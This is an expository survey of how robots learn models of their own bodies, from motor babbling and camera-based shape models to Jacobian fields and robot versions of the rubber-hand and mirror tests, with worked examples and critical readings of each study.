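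The robot arm in Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 Columbia study was a standard commercial model, the WidowX, according to Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn* (2019). The arm made 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each, and a deep neural network had to learn what it needed to know about the arm's geometry from those 100,000 points. Evarts writes that the first self-models were quite inaccurate and did not capture how the joints were connected. The self-models reached four-centimetre accuracy only after more than a day of training.

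Much of the difference between 16 movements and 100,000 points comes from what each program started with. Without equations, a program has to learn what happens in every region of the arm's range. Dividing each joint's range into 18 settings gives 324 combinations for an arm with two joints and 104,976 for one with four. A neural network can interpolate between examples, so it doesn't need one for every combination, but it does need examples from most of the range. Random babbling provides them without anyone having to decide which movements matter.

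The arm scored 100 percent at moving objects in a closed loop, with recalibration between steps, and 44 percent in an open loop, without feedback. The open-loop rate is the better measure of the self-model because closed-loop control can correct small errors before the next step. Without correction, if each of 20 steps adds an error of 2 mm in the same direction, the arm ends up 4 cm off, enough to miss a small ball. Fast reaches without visual feedback were similarly the better test of the body schema in the rubber hand experiments. Judged by its open-loop rate, the self-model was useful but not reliable.

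The arm also used the same model to write "hi" with a marker in its gripper, and Discover reports that this took no further training. Kwiatkowski and Lipson called their paper *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines* because the model describes the arm and leaves the choice of task to a separate program. However, in *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, Hu, Yu and Tan (2024) class it with the 2006 robot among the early task-specific methods, and reserve "task-agnostic" for models of the whole robot. Both descriptions are defensible, because a model can serve several tasks and still leave out most of the body if those tasks all depend on the part it covers.

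To test recovery, the researchers fitted a deformed 3D-printed part that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The robot babbled again to retrain the network, and Evarts reports "little loss of performance" when it resumed picking up objects, but gives no figure.

This injury was in one respect harder than the shortened leg of 2006, because it changed an angle as well as a length, and the network was not given a list of permitted changes. The drawback is that the retrained network does not identify the damage. Refitting the two-link equations gives a new value for l₂, 0.12, whereas retraining the network only makes its predictions correct again, and an engineer has to work out from them what happened to the arm.

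Evarts's claim that the arm started from scratch, without even knowing whether it was a spider, a snake or an arm, is true of its shape. But the number of joints was built in from the start, because a network that predicts the results of commands to four motors needs an input for each motor. The designers also supplied a record of where the arm had gone, a rule for scoring predictions against it, and the tasks.

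Lipson compares the babbling arm to a newborn in its crib. The comparison is loose because infants also learn about their bodies through touch, while the arm has only joint angles and positions. Hoffmann and colleagues note that babies spend much of their early months looking at and touching themselves. When a baby touches her own foot, she feels it in both her hand and her foot, but when she touches a blanket, she feels it only in her hand.

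### More joints, more benefit

A robot can learn a task without a self-model by learning directly which commands bring success. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, compared learning with and without a self-model in robots of differing complexity. They found that the advantage of a self-model grew with the number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a robot can move. This number accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the benefit (R² = 0.90).

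This is probably because a body with more joints has far more possible behaviours, and a robot with a self-model can easily test many of them in simulation. A simple machine has less to gain. The two-link arm could learn to reach a handful of targets by trial and error almost as easily as it could learn its own lengths. R² measures how closely the benefit follows the number of joints, not how large the benefit is.

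### Finding the order of the links

The four-legged robot's program had a list of possible bodies, and the Columbia network had a fixed set of motors. Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin (2023), in *Machine learning–driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology*, asked how much of its structure a robot could learn from "unorganized proprioceptive signals". Proprioceptive signals here are readings from sensors inside the robot, such as those for joint angles or the motion of a link. They are unorganized in that the program is not given a plan of how the parts that produce them fit together.

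Their method compares the signals by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. For two signals X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the signals are independent.

A simplified case shows why this can reveal a body's structure. Add a third link, a hand, to the flat arm, and put a sensor on each link that measures how fast it turns. When the shoulder moves, all three links turn. When the elbow moves, only the forearm and hand do, and when the wrist moves, only the hand does. The three readings are therefore

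- upper arm: v₁
- forearm: v₁ + v₂
- hand: v₁ + v₂ + v₃

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the speeds of the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints. If the joints move independently, with normally distributed speeds of equal spread, the forearm and the hand share 0.79 bits of information, the upper arm and the forearm 0.50, and the upper arm and the hand only 0.29. A program that links the signals with the most in common will connect the hand to the forearm and the forearm to the upper arm. It has then found the order of the links without anyone telling it which sensor was where.

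The order alone does not give the lengths. An inertial sensor can help estimate them because it measures acceleration as well as rotation. When a link turns about a joint, points farther from the joint accelerate more, so the sensor's acceleration readings depend on its distance from the joint.

The structure a robot infers depends on how it moves. If a walking robot swings its left and right legs in step, their signals will share a lot of information even though the legs are not attached to each other. A robot that learned only from its normal gait could therefore infer a joint that doesn't exist. Random, independent movement removes this false connection, which is one reason to start with motor babbling before the robot learns to do anything useful.

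Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin's accompanying files, published as *Data from: Machine learning driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology* (2023), contain signals from an experiment with inertial sensors on an arm, a simulated arm, a six-legged robot and a humanoid. An arm is a single chain of links, but the six-legged robot and the humanoid have limbs that branch from a trunk, so a method that could only put links in a line would fail on them.

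Engineers usually assume that they know a robot's structure and use outside measuring devices only to calibrate it. The designers here relied on much less, supplying only the sensors and the principle for comparing their signals. Hu and colleagues object that the inertial method requires many sensors on the robot's links. Someone has to attach them, and a link without a sensor may not be distinguishable in the data. So although the robot discovers how its parts fit together, whoever places the sensors has already decided much of what counts as a part.

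### From movement data alone to movement with images

Recent self-models more often combine movement data with camera images. Hu and colleagues train theirs on joint angles and ordinary photographs from several viewpoints, partly to avoid covering the robot in sensors. The humanoid that Chen, Gao and colleagues described in 2026 learned from its joint readings and a fixed camera. In these systems, as in the two-link arm, the joint angles record the posture but cannot show how long the links are. The camera replaces the sensor that measured the position of the arm's hand, and it also records the rest of the body.

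## Robots that learn their own shape from cameras

A robot whose self-model covers only its gripper can hit the table with its elbow while reaching for a cup. A model learned from camera images can prevent this by including the space the rest of the body fills.

### A model of occupied space

*Fully body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model that later researchers usually compare theirs with. Its neural network takes the joint angles q of a four-jointed arm and the coordinates of any point x in space, and computes the signed distance d(x, q) from x to the nearest part of the arm's surface. The distance is negative inside the body, zero on the surface and positive outside.

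Suppose, for example, that the flat two-link arm has links 0.30 m and 0.20 m long and 4 cm thick, with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°. The point (0.30, 0.10) lies on the centre line of the forearm, 2 cm beneath the surface, so d = −0.02. If the elbow straightens, the same point is 8 cm clear of the arm and d = 0.08. If the elbow returns to 90° and a ball with a radius of 4 cm is centred at (0.15, 0.05), d at that point is 0.03. This is less than the ball's radius, so the ball and the upper arm collide. The hand is 21 cm from the ball's centre, so a model of the hand alone would not detect the collision.

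The researchers put the real arm inside a ring of five depth cameras, which record the colour of each pixel and the distance to whatever appears there. The arm moved at random while the cameras recorded where its surface was. One part of the network processes the coordinates of a point, another processes the joint angles, and the network combines the two results to calculate the distance from the point to the arm's surface.

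According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), the network finished learning after about three hours, and the robot stopped. The model was accurate to about 1 percent of the workspace, or about a centimetre in a workspace a metre across. When the researchers displayed its output, Hod Lipson saw "a sort of gently flickering cloud" that surrounded the arm and followed it as it moved. The announcement likens the model to a person's body image, though learning from cameras does not by itself make it one. Lipson calls the robot's self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans".

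A planning program can use such a model to touch a target by searching for joint angles that bring d to zero at the target. It can avoid an obstacle by rejecting any posture that would put part of the obstacle inside the arm. The arm used its self-model to reach a sphere while avoiding a block.

Chen and colleagues also tested the arm with a broken motor and with a stick attached to it. Either change makes the recorded shape differ from the predicted one. A model of the whole shape can also help find the cause of the mismatch, which the network in the 2019 Columbia arm could not do. If a motor is stuck, some set of joint angles will still make the predicted shape match the recorded one, and the angle that differs from the commanded one indicates the faulty motor. No set of angles will produce a match if a stick is attached. After more training on new recordings, the model matched the altered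 arm.

People had placed and calibrated the five cameras, and the network was given the joint angles, so Columbia Engineering overstated the result when it announced that the robot had learned all this "without any human assistance". Kejun Hu and colleagues point out that the model gives the space the body fills but cannot directly give the position of a particular link. For example, it shows that some part of the arm is at the point (0.30, 0.10), but not that this part is the forearm.

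### One camera and a silhouette

Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. This makes the problem harder because a photograph doesn't record distances. Their program also keeps only the robot's silhouette from each photograph.

A single silhouette fits many solid shapes. A ball and a plate facing the camera, for example, both appear as a disc. Views from other sides would settle the matter, and the researchers obtained these without moving the camera. The first two joints of their arm turn everything beyond them left and right, and up and down. For the program, this is equivalent to keeping those joints still and moving the camera around the arm. It converts each point x into the coordinates that the point would have in that case:

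x′ = (R_pitch(A₁) R_yaw(A₀))⁻¹ x

Here A₀ and A₁ are the angles of the first two joints, and the two R terms are rotations about their axes. Three networks then do the rest:

1. The coordinates encoder processes x′.
2. The kinematic encoder processes the angles of the other two joints.
3. The predictive module combines their outputs and computes a density σ, which shows whether the body fills the point, and a visibility α, which shows whether the camera can see it.

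The program draws a predicted silhouette by following the line of sight from each pixel and adding up σ × α at 64 points along it. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. The program needs the visibility term because the far side of the arm has no effect on the picture. The network produced only black images when the researchers tried the standard drawing formulas of neural radiance fields, an established technique for reconstructing scenes from photographs.

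Their own method also sometimes predicted black everywhere early in training, which can give a low error because most of each picture is black background. The researchers restarted training when this happened, and for the first 200 rounds they used only the central 50 by 50 pixels of each 100 by 100 image.

They trained and validated the model on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others, using two arms that differed in the mounting angle of the third motor. The predicted silhouettes had a lower error than either a randomly chosen training image or the training image with the closest joint angles. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that the network did more than retrieve the nearest example. The model took up 333 KB, compared with 1.1 MB for the earlier approach.

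To control reaching, Yuhang Hu and colleagues trained a second version of the model on images that showed only the blue tip of the arm. The program averaged the positions of all the points this version marked as filled, then adjusted the joint angles until that average fell on the target. The real arm traced a three-dimensional spiral and, in another task, went around obstacles whose positions the program already had. The researchers then fitted a bent link. Retraining the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images brought its predictions back towards the real shape.

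These demonstrations show that the model can guide an arm, but Yuhang Hu and colleagues measured its errors only in two-dimensional images, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their claim to have eliminated the need for "kinematic priors" (advance knowledge of how the robot moves) is also too strong. The equation for x′ already contains the effects of the first two joints, so the network had to learn the effects of only two of the four joints.

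The researchers compare the robot to a person looking in a mirror, but the robot did not have to work out which part of the picture was its own body. They had painted the arm black and blue and put it in front of a plain background, and a colour filter picked it out.

### Clutter and noise

The colour filter depends heavily on the plain background. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, repeated the experiments with the original data and code, then built a similar four-jointed arm. They tested the filter against pictures of leaves and pigeons and in an ordinary laboratory. They scored each extracted silhouette by dividing the area it shared with the true silhouette by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The filter scored between 0.15 and 0.25 because it mistook leaves, parts of a roof and dark laboratory equipment for parts of the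 robot.

Replacing the filter with a network that classifies each pixel as robot or background raised the scores to between 0.67 and 0.71. That is a large improvement, but the outlines are still rough. When two silhouettes of equal size score 0.7, nearly a fifth of each lies outside the other. The scores also measure only the silhouettes, not the self-models that a robot would learn from them. And the network has to learn from images in which the robot's pixels are already correctly labelled, which brings back some of the outside help that self-modelling is supposed to remove.

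In a separate test, Rezvani and colleagues degraded the images with blur, random black and white pixels, and random changes in brightness. The self-model's error rose three- to fivefold. They then cleaned the images with a filter suited to each kind of noise, and the error fell to between 0.0061 and 0.0064 for the original method and between 0.0054 and 0.0059 for their own version. Retrieving the stored image with the closest joint angles gave an error of 0.010. If the self-model's error before degradation was near 0.006, a threefold rise would take it to about 0.018, making the self-model less accurate than the stored image.

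The recovery is encouraging, but Rezvani and colleagues had added the noise themselves and knew which filter to use. A robot in a dusty workshop would first have to work out which filter to use.

### How each point moves with each command

The models of Boyuan Chen and Yuhang Hu both take joint angles as input, so they need a robot with joints and with sensors to measure them. A soft robot may have neither. A rubber finger that air pressure bends along its whole length has no elbow angle to report. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, therefore let the camera image take the place of the joint angles. From one image, their network computes how each point of the robot will move if a motor command changes slightly. In symbols,

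δx = J(x, I) δu

where I is the image, δu is the change in the commands, δx is the resulting movement of the point x, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each command moves the point in each direction. Since every point has its own table, the researchers call the whole a Jacobian field.

On the two-link arm, with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand is at (0.30 m, 0.20 m). Turning the shoulder by 1° moves the hand 3.5 mm to the left and 5.2 mm up. Turning the elbow by 1° moves it 3.5 mm straight left. A point halfway along the upper arm moves 2.6 mm up when the shoulder turns by 1° and stays still when the elbow turns, which shows that the elbow motor does not move the upper arm. Across all points, the field shows which motor moves which part of the body. Li and colleagues found that their network learned this without anyone labelling the motors or the parts.

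A shape model such as Chen's predicts the space the body will fill at any set of joint angles, including angles far from the current ones. A Jacobian field predicts the direction each part will move next from the posture in the image. Li and colleagues' system also reconstructs the robot's shape, but it uses the field for control.

The field is accurate only for small movements. For a shoulder turn of 90°, the formula would put the hand of the two-link arm 67 cm from the shoulder, although the arm is only 50 cm long. The controller avoids this problem by moving in short steps. About 12 times a second, it compares the current image with the desired one and sends the command that should reduce the difference.

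Training used two to three hours of video from 12 depth cameras, which recorded each robot carrying out random commands. Software tracked how points moved across the images. At each training step, the program took an image from one camera, predicted the movement a command would cause, drew that movement as it would appear from another camera, and compared the result with that camera's recording. The system can work with a single camera only after training.

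Li and colleagues tried it on four very different machines:

- a 3D-printed hand, part soft and part rigid, that costs about $300 and runs on air pressure
- a soft, wrist-like platform
- a rigid commercial hand with 16 joints
- a cheap hobby arm with loose gears and no sensors

The commercial hand opened and closed its fingers with errors of less than 3° per joint and less than 4 mm at each fingertip. The researchers used the hand's own accurate sensors to measure these errors, but not to control the hand. With the soft hand on a conventional arm, the system picked a tool out of a glass and pushed an apple with it. An earlier version of the work, *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports an average error of less than 6 mm for the hobby arm, which drew a square and the letters "MIT" in the air.

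They also glued a rod to the soft platform and hung 350 g of weights on it, so that the platform tilted even at rest. Without retraining, the platform still reached its target posture to within 7.3 mm. Like the 2019 Columbia arm's perfect score with feedback, this result reflects both the model and the feedback. The weights changed how the platform responded to commands, and the controller could correct for that because it received feedback after each step.

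Li and colleagues say that their method assumes nothing about a robot's materials, motors or sensors. It does assume that small changes in a command have proportional effects and that neighbouring points respond similarly. They consider both assumptions essential for handling postures and commands not in the training data. These assumptions are much weaker than those built into a list of links and joints, and they hold for rubber as well as metal.

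### From implicit to explicit kinematics

The kinematics is implicit in all these networks, as it was in the 2019 Columbia arm. A program can query the network but cannot look up an elbow's position in it. Two newer models also learn from photographs but store more of the body's structure explicitly.

Both use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as thousands of small, soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. A program can draw the object from any angle by projecting the ellipsoids onto an image. Kejun Hu and colleagues first photograph the robot from many sides in a resting posture and fit the ellipsoids to the photographs. They then group nearby ellipsoids into units they call neural bones. A network takes the joint angles and computes how each bone turns and shifts, and each ellipsoid moves with the bones around it.

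The resulting model has parts that a program can track separately. It also includes the robot's colours and surface patterns, and it needs no depth cameras. But its bones do not necessarily match the robot's real links. The user can choose the number of bones, and the researchers gave a real four-joint arm seven because its large base needed several. The rule that connects joint angles to movement is still inside a network, so the kinematics is only partly explicit.

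Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, removed that network too. In their model each ellipsoid belongs to one rigid link, and each rotating joint has a screw axis, which is the line in space about which the joint turns. To find where a link is, the program starts from the resting posture and applies the rotations of all the joints between the base and the link:

T(q) = exp(ξ̂₁q₁) exp(ξ̂₂q₂) … exp(ξ̂ₙqₙ)

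Each ξ̂ contains the direction and position of one axis, q is the angle of that joint, and exp turns the two into a rotation about the axis. Only the axes have to be learned. For the two-link arm lying straight, they pass through (0, 0) and (0.30, 0), and the distance between them is the length of the upper arm.

To find a joint's axis, the robot moves that joint while the others stay still, and an outside camera follows a marker on the gripper. The marker moves along a circle whose centre lies on the axis. If the elbow of the straight arm turns by 90° and the hand goes from (0.50, 0) to (0.30, 0.20), the elbow must be at (0.30, 0). The marker can sit anywhere on the hand, because moving it changes the circle but not its centre.

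Chen and Tan tested the model on a real six-jointed arm, a simulated seven-jointed arm and a simulated four-legged robot. On the real arm, they compared its predictions of the marker's position with measurements at 15 postures. The median error was 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated nominal model. The nominal model was based on the manufacturer's description of the arm and aligned with the same measuring system. The self-model was closer in 13 of the 15 postures. Some of this advantage may come from Chen and Tan's use of marker measurements to learn the axes, since calibration changed only the nominal model's alignment and the position of its marker.

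The advantage did not carry over to reaching. The self-model produced usable joint angles for 14 of 15 targets and the nominal model for 12. On the 12 targets both models could attempt, the arm missed by a median of 6.0 mm with the self-model and 4.8 mm with the nominal model. Feedback from the marker cut the self-model's error from 6.2 to 4.3 mm over its 14 targets. These are small samples from one arm, with every joint within 20° of its zero position. They show that a learned model can compete with the manufacturer's, but not that it is better.

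The explicit model also required more information in advance. Chen and Tan supplied the order in which the joints connect, which Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin's method was designed to discover. They also supplied calibrated cameras, silhouettes of the robot and the marker measurements. The advantage is that an engineer can read off the position of every joint, although storing those positions does not settle whether the model has anything like the structure of a thought.

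| Self-model | Input for learning | Stored form | Information available | Tasks shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Joint angles and five depth cameras | A network that computes signed distance | Whether the body fills a given point | Touching a target, avoiding an obstacle, finding and recovering from damage |
| Yuhang Hu and colleagues | Joint angles and silhouettes from one ordinary camera | Three networks | Which points the body fills; position of the tip | Tracing a spiral, avoiding obstacles, recovering from a bent link |
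| Li and colleagues | Random commands and video from 12 depth cameras | A network that computes shape and a Jacobian field from an image | How each command moves each point | Grasping, pushing, drawing in the air, moving under an added load |
| Kejun Hu and colleagues | Joint angles and colour photographs from many sides | Ellipsoids in groups, and a network that moves them | Position, movement and appearance of each part | Motion planning, finding joint angles for a target |
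| Chen and Tan | Joint angles, photographs, order of the joints, marker positions | Ellipsoids with link labels, and a list of joint axes | Position of every joint axis and link | Reaching with a real arm; picking, placing and walking in simulation |

### Why a good picture does not prove correct kinematics

Chen and Tan could replace the axes in their model without changing anything else, because the axes are separate from the ellipsoids. They made two versions for the simulated arm, one with axes learned from images alone and the other with axes learned from the gripper's movement. They then measured how well each version reproduced images of the arm and predicted the gripper's position.

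The two versions produced almost equally good images. Their peak signal-to-noise ratios, a standard measure of image similarity, were 0.55 decibels apart, or about 13 percent in squared pixel error. But the version that had learned its axes from images misplaced the gripper by 34.19 mm on average, compared with 2.49 mm for the other, a 13.7-fold difference. When Chen and Tan changed the background from white to black, the less accurate version scored slightly better on image similarity, although its kinematics had not changed.

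Such an error can be too small to see in an image. Suppose a model of the two-link arm puts the elbow's axis 1 cm from its true position. The predicted hand position is off by less than 2 mm after a 10° bend and by 14 mm after a 90° bend. Yuhang Hu's camera stood a metre from the arm with a 42° field of view, so each of the 100 pixels across the picture covers nearly 8 mm. The smaller error would shift the outline by less than a quarter of a pixel. In an arm with seven joints, several small errors can add up to a larger one at the gripper.

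A good solution from the planning program doesn't show that the model is accurate either. For both versions of the simulated arm, the program found joint angles that put the predicted gripper within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.28 mm with one version and by 7.64 mm with the other, because the second model described the arm less well. With the four-legged robot, the version that had learned from images had the smaller error within the model, but it misplaced its feet by 79 mm, compared with 8 mm for the other version. It also walked about 10 cm less in the same four step cycles.

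Chen and Tan compared the four-legged robot's true joint axes with the ones learned from images. For three of its twelve joints, the wrong axes fitted the images better than the true ones, and for four others there was hardly any difference. More training on the same images would not correct these errors, because it only improves the fit to those images. Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model for control needs to be checked against physical measurements, such as where the gripper ends up.

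Li and colleagues measured real fingertip and marker positions, so their results already include such a check. Yuhang Hu and colleagues measured only image error, so their low scores are weak evidence that the model had the arm's kinematics right. The spiral is better evidence, but they did not report a measured distance between the tip and its intended path.

Depth cameras remove some of the ambiguity because they record shape in three dimensions, but not all of it. One link of the simulated seven-jointed arm is nearly a cylinder, so when it turns about its long axis, it fills the same space and looks almost the same. Chen and Tan had to mark the link in the images because its rotation was so hard to see. A model of occupied space could be accurate at every point around such a link and still contain nothing about its rotation, even though a robot needs that rotation to turn a screwdriver.

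## Robots that tell their own body from other things

The robots that learned their shape from cameras did not have to work out which body in the image was their own. Yuhang Hu's colour filter, for example, would have kept both arms if two arms of the same colours had been in view. The self-models that Bongard's robots shared also contained no information about whose body they described. A robot that works beside people or other robots also needs a way to identify which body in view is its own.

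*Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two strategies roboticists have tried for identifying a robot's own body. The first treats the body as whatever is always there, so the robot learns what its hand and arm look like. The second treats the body as whatever moves when the robot commands it to, which requires no knowledge of the robot's appearance. Most of the experiments below use some version of the second strategy.

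### Predict, compare, label

In the basic mechanism, a forward model predicts what the camera should record after a command. The program then compares this prediction with the actual recording and labels whatever matches as "self."

Suppose a robot sees two hands, A and B, and does not know which is its own. It sends four commands, one per second. The table gives the predicted and observed sideways movement of each hand in centimetres, with movement to the left as negative.

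| Command | Predicted | Hand A | Hand B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −5.0 | −4.6 | −5.1 |
| Left | −5.0 | −5.3 | 4.7 |
| Stay still | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Right | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

After one second, B is the better match, because it happened to move left at the same time. The program therefore has to add up evidence. If e is the error at each step and σ is the typical error of the camera, a suitable score for each hand is

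score = −Σ e² / 2σ²

With σ set to 0.5 cm, A scores −0.02 × 16 = −0.32 after the first second and B scores −0.02. After four seconds, A scores −0.66 and B scores −290, and the program labels A as its own.

Under the same rule, the robot would also count its hand's shadow and reflection, and a stick it was holding, as parts of its body, since all of these move on command. It would not count its own arm if the motor had failed.

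Psychologists have a similar theory, called the comparator model, of the sense of agency, the feeling of producing an action oneself. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on how people experience control over their choices, summarises the model and some of the evidence for it. In a 1999 experiment, participants moved one hand, and two robotic arms turned the movement into a touch on the other palm. The touch felt more intense the further it departed from the movement in time or space. People evidently feel a touch less strongly when it matches what their own movement should produce.

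### A rubber hand illusion for a robot

Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018) ran the rubber hand experiment on a robot arm and 20 volunteers in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*. They believed it was the first replication on a robot to be compared with human data. The robot had a camera on its head, 117 skin cells with proximity sensors, and noisy readings from three joints. It moved at random to learn where its hand appears in the camera image at given joint angles. The researchers then covered the robot's arm, and an experimenter touched it and a visible fake arm at the same time.

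The program held an estimate of the joint angles and kept adjusting it to reduce its prediction errors. The joint readings pulled the estimate towards the real posture, and the touches on the fake arm pulled it towards the fake one. How much a visible touch counted depended on a formula of the form

exp(−b₁d² − b₂δ²)

where d is the distance between the touch and the expected position of the hand, and δ is the mismatch in timing between the seen touch and the felt one. Hinz and her colleagues set b₂ to 25. If δ is in seconds, a gap of 0.2 seconds cuts the value to 37 percent, and a gap of half a second cuts it to 0.2 percent.

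The researchers judged success by whether the robot's estimate drifted as people's judgements do. They placed the rubber hand at six distances from the volunteers' real hand, from 15 to 40 cm. At the three shortest distances, the volunteers' judgements drifted by 13 to 15 mm on average. At the other three, they drifted by 4 to 8 mm, which was not reliably different from zero. The robot's estimate also drifted towards the fake arm at short distances and hardly at all at long ones.

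This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula already contains the two conditions that produce the illusion in people, closeness and synchrony, and the researchers tuned its parameters to the human data. Those data were also noisy. At 15 cm, the standard deviation was 27 mm, nearly twice the average drift. None of the six distances gave a significant result on its own after correction for multiple tests, although the three shortest did when combined.

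Hinz and colleagues favour the theory that the brain merges the signals from the seen and felt touches, as their robot does, so that the real hand and the rubber hand both seem to move towards a point between them. On the rival theory, the brain decides whether the touches have a common cause or different causes. Merging also predicts that people will misjudge the position of the rubber hand, but the volunteers did so reliably at only one distance out of six.

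The robot also reproduced only the drift in the human illusion, not the feeling of ownership. The volunteers answered questions about what they had felt, and their answers did not correlate with their drift. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average response to the statement that the rubber hand felt like their own was about −5. Hinz and her colleagues therefore treat drift and the feeling of ownership as separate processes, and suggest that prediction error might explain the drift without being enough to explain ownership. Their program had no variable for ownership. It assumed that there was one arm, which belonged to the robot, and estimated only where that arm was.

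A later experiment with the humanoid iCub, in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023), varied the angle of the hand instead of the distance. The drift was small at small angles and zero at large ones.

### Two robots in front of a mirror

A robot looking in a mirror sees an arm moving in a place where it has no arm. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) tested whether a robot could still use prediction error to identify the arm as its own. TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a camera in its head and a seven-joint arm, waved its hand left and right in front of a full-length mirror. It paused at random for up to three seconds so that the rhythm would be hard to match by chance.

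At first the program could not predict where the hand would appear in the mirror, so it did not label the reflection as itself. It then learned in about ten seconds how the arm's joint angles related to the movement in the mirror. After that its predictions were accurate, and evidence built up until the program labeled the reflection "it is me". This happened in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions in front of the mirror.

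The researchers then replaced the mirror with a similar robot that made the same movements but paused at random. There was no relation for the program to learn, so its errors stayed large and it classified the other robot as not itself. It also classified a person who tried to copy the movements as not itself, because even small delays lowered the probability. It would have classified a perfectly synchronised partner as itself. Lanillos and colleagues reply that people also feel they control an arm that moves exactly as they intend. The comparison is fair, although a person who made this mistake could usually discover it by other means.

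Two design choices made the program's task much easier. The program tracked only one moving patch in the image, so it never had to choose between two arms in view at once. The researchers also gave it a network already trained to judge whether movement in the image depended on the robot's own actions, assuming that the robot had previously watched its hand move in front of it. At the mirror, the program still had to learn where the reflected hand would appear.

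The robot sometimes began to imitate the movements of the person or the other robot, which was not planned. This happened when their hand shifted the program's estimate of the robot's own arm toward that hand, much as the fake arm did in the rubber hand experiment.

Lanillos and his colleagues say that this is not the mirror test that animals pass. In that test, an experimenter secretly marks the subject's face and watches whether the subject touches the mark after looking in a mirror. Gordon Gallup published the test for chimpanzees in 1970, and Beulah Amsterdam published it for infants in 1972. Children pass at around 20 months. Hoffmann and colleagues divide the test into three steps: recognising the reflection as oneself, noticing the mark, and reaching for it. They built a system for Nao, a small humanoid robot, that concentrates on noticing the mark.

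A neural network learned to predict what the robot's face looks like in the mirror at different head angles, from 800 images on the first of two real robots. A mark shows up as a prediction error. But the eyes and reflections of light also cause large errors, so the program subtracts the average error μ for each pixel and divides by its variance σ²:

salience = (|I − Î| − μ) / σ²

Here, I is the pixel's brightness and Î is its predicted brightness. Suppose a pixel on the eye has an average error of 0.10 and a variance of 0.04, and a pixel on the cheek has an average error of 0.02 and a variance of 0.001. A new error of 0.20 gives a salience of 2.5 on the eye and 180 on the cheek. In simulation, the researchers measured the share of the detected area that lay on the mark. When they left out the variance, many other parts of the face also stood out, and this share fell.

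To teach the robot to reach, the researchers manually moved its head and arm so that it touched different places on its face. A second network learned to convert the position of the mark in the image into five joint angles. Nao then reached for sticky notes of various sizes and colours on its face, and a second Nao with a different face did the same after retraining. The researchers show examples of these trials but give no success rate.

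The researchers assumed the first step, that Nao recognizes the reflection as itself, and this affects what the robot can be said to have passed. They say that an animal should not pass if it takes the reflection for another animal with a mark and then checks its own forehead. Nao's program does not distinguish that case from self-recognition. If Nao faced an identical robot with a note on its cheek, it would presumably reach for its own cheek.

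### Baby Sophia

More recently, researchers have tried to get the robot to discover its body with less help. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated infant by reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The rewards stand in for curiosity. The infant earns 5 points the first time it ever touches a body part, and 1 point the first time it touches that part in an episode. The reward for further touches shrinks and eventually becomes negative, which the researchers call an anti-boredom mechanism. The infant also earns bonuses for touching many parts and for using both hands about equally.

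The infant practised from a fixed starting posture for the first half of training and from random postures for the second. After eight million steps, it touched 32 of 34 body parts. It reached 26 when it practised only from a fixed posture and 24 when it practised only from random ones.

The infant also learned hand regard, the habit of watching one's own hands that babies develop at around two months. This involves telling self from other. The infant made 10,000 random movements while the program followed patches in the image and compared their paths with the joint readings. If the correlation was above 0.6, the program classed the patch as a hand and recorded its colour and size. The infant then earned rewards for keeping its hands in view. It kept its left hand in sight of both eyes more than 98 percent of the time but almost never looked at its right, because watching one hand already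 earned high rewards and it did not explore enough to find something better.

Zarifis and colleagues attribute these results to curiosity alone, with no external supervision. Nobody showed the infant what to do, but the researchers had grouped its 17,175 touch sensors into named body regions, and the reward for contact depended on which hand had touched which part. The program therefore did not have to work out that the hand and the part belonged to the same body. The hand detector also stopped checking for correlation once it had learned a colour and size, so someone else's hand of the same colour and size would have earned the same reward. The researchers describe no test of this.

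### A humanoid among other bodies

The humanoid that Chen and colleagues trained in 2026 had to choose between its own body and another one in the same image. A general-purpose program first cut out the two silhouettes. One network then encoded the robot's posture (its joint angles and heading), another encoded each silhouette, and the system chose the silhouette whose code was closer to the posture's code.

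The system used timing, rather than labels, to learn which silhouette was the robot's. One of the two silhouettes in each image must fit the robot's posture at that moment, while silhouettes from other moments usually do not, because the robot moves. During training, the system raised the similarity between each posture and the image from the same moment, and lowered it for images from other moments. The other body's shape varies independently of the robot's joints, so only the robot's own silhouette can consistently improve the match.

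The system chose correctly in 99.7 percent of test images with a person and in 99.5 percent of simulated images with an identical robot. The second result matters more because only posture could distinguish the two robots. General vision-language models scored between 43 and 77 percent on the same tasks.

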